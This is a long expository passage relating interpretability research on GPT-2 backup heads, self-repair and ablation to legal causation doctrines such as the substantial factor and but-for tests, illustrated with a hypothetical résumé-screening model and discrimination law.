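Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a mechanism in GPT-2 small that resembles the standby network. They studied sentences about two people, like those in Li and Janson's experiment. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". The margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples.

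The researchers traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To check for others, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages taken over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers, and the other four behaved in various other ways.

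This result led Wang and colleagues to look for a stricter test of a circuit. Theirs reproduced 87 per cent of the margin when they knocked out everything outside it. But if a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough, a researcher who finds only one of them will get a good result on that test. They therefore proposed a test of completeness. With M for the model, C for the circuit, K for any set of components in the circuit and F for the average margin, the quantity

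|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. If K is the one circuit that the researcher found, the left-hand term collapses while the model carries on with the other circuit, and the gap is large.

The gap was small when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin. So even a circuit that included the known backups left out something the model could use.

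Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the same heads with a method for finding backups. They remove a known set S, such as the name movers, and compute for every other head u

growth(u) = (effect of removing u once S is gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model).

A backup should have a large growth score, and an irrelevant head should score about zero. In the tests, removing the three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

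Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best standard method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 0.40, so it was detecting backups for these particular heads rather than just signs of a damaged model.

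They also proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. For example, if the standby network also contained a useless component that always outputs 0, B and that component would have the same activation in the original run, and removing either would have no effect. The two would behave differently only after A was removed.

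Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads produced the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence of backup repair in one well-studied circuit. Across four kinds of mechanism, the growth scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also requires the analyst to know which components to remove first.

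### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair is the general term for later components compensating for one that an experimenter has removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared each remaining layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement.

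After an ablation, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the preferred answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Ablating a middle layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would therefore suggest that it added only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

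Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one task. They covered several model families and used a million tokens of text for most of the smaller models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the rest of the model overcompensated, and removing a head improved the prediction. An auditor can therefore learn little about one applicant's rejection from an average rate of self-repair.

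Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the self-repair to layer normalisation, which divides the running sum by a measure of its overall size before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. Suppose the score of the right token is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up everything else by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 grows to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this effect accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair, which they treat as a rough figure.

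That explanation does not apply to the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, and the method identified them more accurately than before, with a score of 0.983.

### Standing counterweights

Removing a component can also have little effect because another component was already cancelling it. McGrath and colleagues describe this with the equation y = x + f, where x is the component's output, f is a later response to it, and y is the final result. In self-repair, f is 0 until someone removes x, and then f takes the value x had. In what they call erasure, f equals −x, so y is already 0 before x is removed. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but x contributed to y only in self-repair.

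Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair is partial cancellation of this kind. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements that differed in only one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on its true-or-false verdict. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal in steps instead of simply removing it.

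With a for the neuron's activation on the original statement and a′ for its activation on the paired statement, they define the dose of any replacement value v as

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the neuron to its value on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 0 during the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong instead of removing it. Setting it to 0 during the false statement gives a dose of +4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it.

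Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components responded as they varied the dose. A true backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. Instead, between +1 and −1 most of the components they examined changed in an approximately straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ.

Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope. In 52 of those 68, γ was negative, so the component opposed the signal both in the intact model and during the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses well.

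Suppose that in the résumé screener, A adds 2 to the score, a counterweight subtracts half of whatever A adds, and everything else adds −0.5. The score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the software rejects the applicant. Removing A also removes the counterweight's −1, so the score falls by 1, to −0.5. No backup component took over when A was removed, although a fall of 1 instead of 2 looks like a repair of 50 per cent. The counterweight was already acting in the applicant's favour, so a report that described it as a backup cause of rejection would have its role backwards.

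In GPT-2's naming circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads, and the seven that followed the straight-line pattern were all counterweights. Some of Gong and colleagues' measurements also fit this account. The backup heads were already partly active, contributing 0.57 to the margin before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards, and their response grew gradually as the experimenters removed more name movers. Rushing and Nanda likewise observed backup heads copying names in ordinary text. However, Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one true-or-false task at a single position in the text, and three of the ten heads did not follow the pattern. Their evidence shows that an auditor can't infer a standby cause from a weak ablation effect, but it doesn't rule out standby causes in models.

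### Causes that single removals miss

Mueller argues that researchers who remove one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In his example, either of two neurons can raise a third almost to its maximum. When both are active, removing one makes little difference, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. He expects redundancy to be common, because developers can often delete large parts of a trained network with little loss of performance. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will also miss those kinds more often.

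Testing combinations of components would solve this in principle, but there are too many to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes combined. Current models are much larger. Mueller suggests searching step by step, using more varied inputs, and activating components as well as removing them.

He concedes, however, that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. The network with three components is therefore a better guide to ordinary cases than the one with a cap. Removing any one of its components changes its score but not its decision, so an auditor who asks the developer for scores as well as decisions will detect such components.

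Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and holds that simple ablation would still find the operating cause, missing only the backup. But in the standby network, removing A leaves the score at exactly 1, so simple ablation finds neither component. Mueller's claim is true if the backup compensates only in part. If B supplied 1.2 instead of 2, removing A would lower the score from 1 to 0.2, and the experimenter would notice A from the score, though not from the decision. Measured self-repair is usually partial, as in the 5 per cent drop that Wang and colleagues found, but a drop that small could lead a researcher to dismiss the most important heads in the circuit.

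### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

Removing a component from a run that shows the behaviour is a necessity test. Restoring its activation in a run without the behaviour, as in the language-switching experiment, is a sufficiency test. In the screener, the necessity test starts from the résumé with the gap and the sufficiency test from the matched résumé without it. In three of the five networks in the earlier table, the two tests identify different causes of the decision:

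| Network | Removing one component identifies | Restoring one component identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A and B | Neither |
| Either enough | Neither | A and B |
| Any two of three enough | None | None |
| One large, one small | A | A |
| One operates, one stands by | Neither | A |

When both components are needed, restoring A alone gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is too low for a rejection. When either component is enough, restoring A gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the rejection returns. An auditor who ran only one kind of test would miss every cause in at least two of these networks. With three components, neither test changes the decision, so the auditor has to remove or restore components in pairs or measure the change in the score.

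In the standby network, the result depends on the value the experimenter inserts. B's activation in the original run was 0, so restoring it has no effect, which is correct because B did not contribute to this rejection. If the experimenter instead inserts an activation of 2, the rejection returns and B appears to be a cause. Mueller recommends artificially high activations for finding redundant components, and they are suitable for finding what could cause future rejections. To explain a past rejection, the auditor should insert only activations recorded in that run.

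A sufficiency test shows that A is enough together with everything else in the run that received it. On another applicant's résumé, a different component might subtract 2 and cancel A's effect, so passing the test does not make a component a complete explanation.

### What an ablation with no effect shows

Suppose a developer reports that it removed the component that detects career gaps and the software still rejected the applicant. If the developer did this correctly and stated the replacement value, the result shows that disabling this component alone would not have changed the decision.

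A component may have contributed to a decision even if ablating it leaves the decision unchanged. It may have raised the score by too little to change the decision, or another component may also have been sufficient to produce it. A later component may have compensated for the ablation, or may already have been cancelling the first component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda likewise note that if a model perfectly repairs the loss of a head with a large direct contribution, ablation can't show whether the head is irrelevant or important but compensated for.

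Other experiments can separate some of these explanations. If the auditor removed A while holding later components at their original activations, the standby network's score would fall to −1, showing that A was operating. The same experiment would show no effect in the "either enough" network, because B was already active and holding it at its original activation preserves the rejection. There the auditor would have to restore A alone or remove A and B together. Even if none of these tests showed an effect, an untested combination of components or a large number of very small contributions could penalise gaps, so the developer would not have shown that nothing in the model does.

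A behavioural test on an edited résumé avoids part of this problem. Filling the gap deactivates every component that responds to it, so the applicant would pass in all five networks, whatever backups the model contains. The test fails only if the application itself contains more than one sufficient reason for rejection, for example if the missing licence would also have been enough.

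## The substantial factor test and how large a contribution must be

Many components may each add a little to a rejection score, so an auditor has to decide which contributions are large enough to report as causes. American courts have long faced a similar question under the substantial factor test, which counts conduct as a cause of harm if it contributed substantially to it.

### Three Restatements

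Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces the phrase "substantial factor" to an article Jeremiah Smith published in the *Harvard Law Review* around 1912. Smith was writing about proximate cause and did not dispute the but-for test. He objected to a rule that excused defendants from the improbable consequences of their wrongs, and proposed asking instead whether the wrong was a substantial factor in the damage. By "substantial" he meant considerable rather than slight or trivial.

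A 1920 Minnesota case put the phrase to a second use. A landowner blamed a railway for a bog fire that may have merged with other fires before it reached his property. The trial judge told the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage.

The first Restatement of Torts, in 1934, adopted the substantial factor test, which let courts find a cause where either of two forces would have been enough to produce the harm, and dismiss but-for causes too trivial to matter. Outside the two-force cases, a substantial factor still had to be a but-for cause. The second Restatement, in 1965, kept these rules.

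Both versions listed considerations for judging what is substantial. According to Wright, the 1934 list included the number of other factors and the extent of their effects, whether the defendant had set in motion a force that stayed active until the harm, and the lapse of time. It also included whether the harm looked highly extraordinary in hindsight, but a 1948 revision removed this because a surprising result is no less caused than an expected one. The comparison with other factors is the useful consideration for a network, since an auditor can measure those factors, but the list doesn't specify how large a factor's share must be.

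The third Restatement, published in 2010, dropped the test. It says the test had "proved confusing and been misused", since jurors could take "substantial" to mean either more or less than a but-for cause. It treats factual cause as having no degrees and moves the exclusion of trivial causes to the rules on scope of liability.

Wright also considers the test circular. He cites an instruction that California's Supreme Court approved in 1991, which defined a legal cause of an injury as a cause that is a substantial factor in bringing it about. This definition doesn't help a juror decide whether the conduct was a cause. More broadly, Wright objects that the phrase "substantial factor" merges a question of fact, whether the conduct contributed, with a judgment about how far responsibility should extend.

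### The heroin in *Burrage*

The central issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) was whether contributing to a death is enough to count as causing it. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user on a binge who had already smoked marijuana and injected oxycodone that day. Banka injected some of the heroin at once and more after midnight, and his wife found him dead in the morning. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for selling heroin if death "results from" its use.

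A toxicologist found several drugs in Banka's body. Only morphine, which the body produces from heroin, was above the normal level for a patient taking it as prescribed. He called heroin a contributing factor because it combined with the other drugs to suppress Banka's breathing. A state medical examiner attributed the death to mixed drug intoxication, with heroin, oxycodone and two other drugs all contributing. Neither expert could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though the examiner thought the death would have been much less likely.

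The trial judge told the jurors they only had to find that the heroin was a contributing cause. They convicted Burrage, and he received the 20 years. The Supreme Court reversed that conviction, and Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation. If a baseball team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from its home run in the first inning, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win resulted from the same home run.

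A but-for cause doesn't have to be large. Scalia's example is a man weakened by several diseases who dies after being poisoned, but would have lived without the poison. If the threshold for rejection is 0, a component that contributes 0.01 to a final rejection score of 0.005 is a but-for cause of the rejection, while one that contributes 2 to a final score of 3 is not, because the score would still be 1 without it.

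The government pointed out that at least 46 per cent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. It proposed that a drug count if it contributed to a combined force, such as mixed intoxication, that was itself a but-for cause. The Court answered that Congress could have written "contributes to" and had not. It also doubted that courts could apply the proposal. The government's lawyers said their test excluded causes that were too insubstantial, but they could not say how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia wrote that the test left unclear whether it would be enough for the drug to have made death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or five.

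Those percentages describe how much the heroin raised the chance of death, not how much it contributed to the failure of Banka's breathing. The experts could not measure either one, but an auditor can measure how much a component added to a score.

The Court limited its holding to cases where the defendant's drug was not enough to kill by itself. No expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so the Court did not decide what happens when either of two drugs would have been fatal alone. It also did not decide whether the death had to be foreseeable.

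### States that dropped the test and states that kept it

*Burrage* interpreted one federal statute, and the states make their own rules for negligence. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a case before the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a nurse practitioner had attributed Laura Doull's shortness of breath to asthma and allergies when she had blood clots in her lungs. Doull later died. The jury found that the nurse practitioner was negligent in missing the clots but that the negligence did not cause the death. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old and that an earlier diagnosis that spring would have changed nothing.

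Doull's family argued that the judge should have used the substantial factor test because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed, since a harm can have any number of but-for causes. It abandoned the test for most negligence cases, partly out of concern that jurors who hear "substantial" may punish serious negligence without deciding whether it made any difference. The court wrote a separate instruction for cases like the two fires and kept the substantial factor test for asbestos and other toxic substances. Weigand, who represented the defendants, had argued for this result in an article two years before the decision. A state jury instruction, *Premises Liability* (2024), now quotes the decision's but-for wording.

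Justice Lowy, joined by one colleague, accepted the outcome but defended the substantial factor test because it has jurors begin with what actually happened. He argued that the but-for test makes them begin with an imagined world, and that in a case with many causes they can get lost in combinations of "what if". Defendants can exploit this by blaming someone who is not on trial. Lowy added that the majority cited hardly any Massachusetts cases as evidence of confusion. For a network, his worry about speculation applies mainly where there are too many combinations to test.

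According to the majority, more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases. California uses the substantial factor test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be "more than a remote or trivial factor". An optional sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it, but judges omit this sentence when each of several independent causes would have been enough to cause the harm. The July 2026 supplement to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) does not list No. 430 among its changes, and the companion instruction on multiple causes still refers to a substantial factor. California courts say that the test usually gives the same answers as the but-for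 test but also covers concurrent causes. They warn against putting too much weight on the word "substantial", because even a very minor force that does cause harm qualifies.

In Texas, the word "substantial" makes the test stricter. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant’s Negligence* (2025) reports a decision about a pickup truck that lost control on an icy road, crossed the median and collided with an 18-wheeler whose driver was also negligent. According to Product Law Perspective, the court reversed a verdict of nearly $90 million because the 18-wheeler driver's negligence had to be a substantial factor as well as a but-for cause. *The Most Substantial Factor Analysis of Ambiguous Causation* describes how Minnesota's Supreme Court was still applying a substantial factor test in 2021.

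An auditor who calls a component "a substantial factor" could therefore mean that it was less than decisive, as the term allows in some California cases, or more than decisive, as in Texas. The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by stating how much the component contributed and whether removing it changed the decision.

### How researchers measure size

Interpretability researchers put numbers on contributions, but they still have to choose where to draw the line. One common figure is the share of an effect that a circuit recovers when the rest of the network is knocked out. With F for the output measure, C for the circuit, M for the whole model and ∅ for a run with every component replaced,

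share recovered = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

Wang and colleagues reported a similar kind of figure, 87 per cent, for their naming circuit. Whether that is enough depends on what the circuit is used for. Leaving out 13 per cent of the effect can be acceptable in a summary of how a model usually behaves, but it may not be in an explanation of one close decision.

Researchers also need a rule for which components belong in a circuit. A typical search removes components or connections one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a cutoff. A low cutoff produces a large circuit that reproduces the behaviour well but explains little. Raising the cutoff makes the circuit smaller and easier to read, but may omit real contributors.

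A different approach is to divide the whole effect among the components. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of a cooperative game, does this by averaging over every order in which the components could be switched on:

credit of k = average of [F(components before k, plus k) − F(components before k)].

In the earlier network where either of two components is enough, the score is min(A + B, 2) − 1. Whichever component is added first raises the score by 2, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley credit of 1, which is sensible for that network even though removing either component alone has no effect. But in the standby network, B also has a credit of 1, because it activates whenever A is off. An auditor who relied on Shapley credit alone would assign half of the effect to B, even though B did not operate.

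### Two hundred small contributions

Suppose that 200 features each add 0.01 to an applicant's rejection score, for a total of 2.00, and that the software rejects anyone above 1.50. Removing any 49 of them leaves 1.51, and the software still rejects her. Removing any 50 leaves 1.50, which is not above the threshold, and she passes. Whether one feature caused the rejection depends on the measure:

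| Measure | Result for one feature |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause |
| NESS test | A cause, as a necessary member of a set of 151 |
| Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/50, because 49 others must be removed first |
| Shapley share of the decision | 1/200 |
| Circuit search with a cutoff of 0.005 | Included |
| Circuit search with a cutoff of 0.02 | Excluded, along with the other 199 |

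With the higher cutoff, a developer could truthfully report that the search found no component responsible for the rejection. The share of the score that a circuit recovers can also mislead. A circuit of 150 features recovers 75 per cent but does not reject the applicant, while a circuit of 151 recovers 75.5 per cent and does. A researcher who accepted any circuit above 70 per cent could choose one that does not reproduce the decision.

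The government's theory in *Burrage* would make each feature a cause, since each contributes to a total that is a but-for cause. A leading torts treatise had proposed much the same rule. It treats each person's conduct as a cause if the conduct of several people together is a but-for cause and testing them individually would absolve them all. The Supreme Court noted that no judicial opinion had approved this formulation as of 1984. The rule also needs Halpern's condition that no smaller part of the group would have been enough. Otherwise, an irrelevant feature added to a group of 50 real contributors would count as a cause.

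Some courts count causes of this kind. The notes to California's instruction quote a 2017 tobacco case, *Major v. R.J. Reynolds*, which extended the rule on multiple sufficient causes to cases where "partial combinations" of more than two causes would be enough. Any 151 of the 200 features are such a combination. The third Restatement also accepts a cause that is too small to be sufficient by itself if it is necessary to a sufficient set. Weigand objects that this makes people liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

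In asbestos cases, a worker may have inhaled fibres from many companies' products, and doctors can't tell which fibres caused the cancer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a plaintiff can prove causation without identifying those fibres. Expert testimony must show a reasonable medical probability that exposure to a defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to the plaintiff's risk of cancer.

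Some plaintiffs' experts have argued that any exposure above background levels is a cause. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this "any exposure" theory in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014) and required evidence of the dose. In Massachusetts, jurors in asbestos cases must distinguish a substantial factor from one too slight to reasonably count as contributing, even in combination with others.

A claim that every feature with a contribution above zero caused a rejection has the same weakness as the "any exposure" theory, because both treat tiny contributions the same as large ones. Courts relaxed the rule for asbestos mainly because plaintiffs cannot find out which exposures mattered. That reason does not apply to an auditor, who can measure what each feature added. The remaining difficulty is that no single contribution was decisive.

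The UK Supreme Court addressed that difficulty in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from disease within a set distance of the premises. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions because of cases elsewhere, so the local cases had made no difference. The court held that the restrictions were a response to all the cases together and that each case was an equally effective cause. It gave the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so it did not set a rule for every kind of claim, but the bus example has the same structure as the 200 features.

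Auditors usually learn more from what the small contributors have in common than from any one of them. If 60 of the 200 features respond to a gap in employment, removing those 60 lowers the score to 1.40 and the applicant passes, so the gap-related features are a but-for cause as a group. If only 40 respond to the gap, removing them lowers the score to 1.60 and the outcome does not change. The gap still added to the score, and whether that matters depends on the legal rule.

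### Discrimination law sets different strengths

If the features responded to an applicant's sex or age instead of an employment gap, the statute would determine how strong the link had to be:

| Claim under US federal law | Required link |
|---|---|
| Age discrimination in employment | But-for cause (*Gross*, 2009) |
| Retaliation for complaining of discrimination, under Title VII | But-for cause (*Nassar*, 2013) |
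| Race discrimination in contracts | But-for cause (*Comcast*, 2020) |
| Discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, under Title VII | Motivating factor (1991 amendment) |

Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination at work. The U.S. Supreme Court described how the law's causation standard changed in a footnote to *Burrage*. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Court let workers show that discrimination was a "motivating" or "substantial" factor in a decision. The employer then had to prove that discrimination was not a but-for cause. Congress removed the but-for requirement for these claims in 1991. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law, but does not owe damages. Even under the but-for standard, as *Bostock* shows, a protected trait need not be the only cause.

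Suppose the résumé screener has an internal direction for gender, and a woman's value on it adds 0.2 to her rejection score compared with a man's. The screener rejects anyone who scores above 0. If a woman scores +0.1, giving her the man's value lowers her score to −0.1 and she passes, so the screener's response to gender was a but-for cause of her rejection. A second woman who scores +0.8 would still be rejected at +0.6. If the direction stood for age instead, she would fail the but-for test in *Gross*. In a sex discrimination claim, she might show that sex was a motivating factor, although the employer could limit her remedies by proving that it would have rejected her anyway.

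Title VII gives no minimum size for a motivating factor, so an audit cannot determine whether a contribution of 0.2, or one of 0.002 in the same direction, is legally enough. "Motivating" also refers to the reasons behind an employer's decision. A lawyer would have to connect the software's score to that decision, which an experiment on the network can't do.

### Representing a trait and using it

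A network can represent gender without using it to score anyone. Suppose that a component's activation is (−1, 3) for a man and (1, 3) for an equally qualified woman, so that the first number encodes gender and the second encodes experience. The screener computes the component's contribution by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results:

| Weights | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
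| (0, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A probe would identify gender perfectly in both versions, but only the second uses it. The experimenter can tell the versions apart by giving both applicants the same first number and rerunning the model. In a real network, later layers may combine the information in more complicated ways, so inspecting one set of weights isn't enough. A model may also represent gender for harmless reasons, such as choosing the right pronoun in a summary.

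Karvonen and Marks's 2025 hiring study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provided evidence of use by showing that removing race and gender directions reduced bias in four models. The study also found that instructions against bias, which had worked in simple tests, failed once the prompts included realistic details such as a company description and a demand to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Title VII also protects White and male applicants, so the same legal standards would apply to them.

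The study reports differences in interview rates, which reflect only decisions that change. Suppose the gender direction adds 0.2 to the scores of 1,000 women, and 60 of them end up between 0 and 0.2. The direction raised all 1,000 scores, but removing it would change only 60 decisions, a difference of six percentage points. The difference in rates is therefore closer to the but-for standard than to the motivating-factor standard. It can also hide effects that cancel out, if the direction helps some women get interviews and prevents others from getting them. To assess whether the direction was a motivating factor, an auditor would need the change in each applicant's score.

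An edit that leaves a model's output unchanged also doesn't prove that gender has no effect on that output. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer demographic traits from details such as college affiliations, and those details might affect the output by a route that bypasses the edited direction. The layer at which the edit is made also matters. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that a direction for expertise can also influence hiring. If gender had already lowered a model's estimate of a woman's expertise in an early layer, removing the gender direction in a later layer would leave the lower estimate in place. The auditor would have to edit the gender direction before the model forms that estimate, and then measure both the estimate and the final score.

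## What a model tends to do and what it did in one case

The hiring studies measured changes in rates, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether a component caused her rejection. Courts face the same difficulty in cases about toxic substances, where the best evidence is often a study of many people but the court must decide whether the substance made one plaintiff ill.

### General and specific causation

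The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* (section 28, comment c) distinguishes general causation, which means that a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, which means that it caused this plaintiff's disease. The distinction is unnecessary for a leg broken in a car crash, because other explanations are easy to rule out. But many diseases have several possible causes, and doctors can rarely observe how a disease began, so researchers compare how often it occurs with and without exposure. Such a study can't identify which of the exposed patients would have stayed healthy without the exposure.

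Likewise, "removing this direction lowers rejections among applicants with career gaps" is a claim about general causation, while "this component caused her rejection" is about specific causation.

Courts have found a way to get from one to the other. Suppose that a disease affects 10 in every 1,000 people without an exposure and 25 in every 1,000 people with it. The relative risk is 25/10 = 2.5. About 10 of the 25 would have fallen ill anyway, which leaves 15, or 60 per cent, as the excess. With RR for the relative risk,

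excess share = 1 − 1/RR.

The excess share is above 50 per cent when the relative risk is above 2. Courts have therefore let juries find that an exposure more likely than not caused a plaintiff's disease when a study shows that the exposure more than doubles the risk.

The American Law Institute accepts this reasoning if the study has identified a real causal relationship and measured it reliably, but calls a fixed requirement of doubled risk "usually inappropriate". The plaintiff may differ from the people in the study in dose, age or health. Ruling out other known causes also makes the suspected one more probable. So a relative risk below 2 can be enough in one case, and a higher one can fall short in another. A developer's figure for a component has the same limits if it was measured on engineers' résumés and the applicant is a nurse.

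The comment also mentions evidence from a single patient. If the patient recovers when the exposure stops and falls ill again when it resumes, this supports causation. An auditor can do something similar with one application by neutralising a component of the model and then restoring it. This works better with a model than with a patient, because the first test leaves no trace that could affect the second.

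### Three levels of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about model internals using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but can be jailbroken, meaning that a prompt can get around the refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
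| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal off this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | In one successful jailbreak, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

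A probe gives evidence of association. Ablation over many prompts gives evidence about the effects of intervention, which is close to general causation. Specific causation is counterfactual, because it concerns what the model would have done in one case if its internals had been different. Evidence at one of these three levels does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method had established. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. An auditor could face the same problem if a developer says a feature "encodes" distrust of career gaps but has only a probe to support it.

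### Three hundred rejections

Suppose the résumé screener rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants, but rejects 120 of the same 1,000 when an experimenter neutralises component k with a stated replacement value. The rejection rate falls from 30 to 12 per cent, so the relative rate is 2.5 and the excess share is 60 per cent, as in the disease example.

The experimenter can also compare the two results for each applicant:

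| | Reject with k neutralised | Advance with k neutralised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject in the original run | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Advance in the original run | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Neutralising k would have reversed 200 of the 300 rejections, so k was a but-for cause of two thirds of them. The group figure is lower, at 60 per cent, because it reflects only the net change. Neutralising k would also have caused 20 new rejections, so the total would have fallen by 180.

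Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. Write p₁ for the rejection rate with k and p₀ for the rate without it. If nothing else differs between the two groups, the rates alone show only that

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

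The probability of necessity here lies between 60 and 100 per cent. At the upper bound, neutralising k would lead the model to accept all 300 rejected applicants and reject 120 others. The excess share equals the probability of necessity only if k never helps any applicant. Tian and Pearl therefore regard a relative risk above 2 as a conservative test for "more probable than not".

Opposite effects of this kind can cancel out completely. If neutralising k reversed 200 rejections and caused 200 new ones, the rejection rate would stay at 30 per cent. The relative rate would be 1, even though two thirds of the original rejections depended on k.

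Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, gives a second reason why the group figure can be too low. He criticises a South Korean Supreme Court decision on whether population studies can show that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. From a relative risk of 20, he calculates a probability of at least 95 per cent that smoking caused the disease in a typical smoker who has it. He says "at least" because smoking may have caused cancer in someone who would have developed it anyway, which is a case of preemption. The 100 applicants whom the screener rejects either way may include similar cases. Even the paired comparison misses those, so the auditor would need the tests for backup components. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an article on methods in epidemiology, calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess share as the probability of causation.

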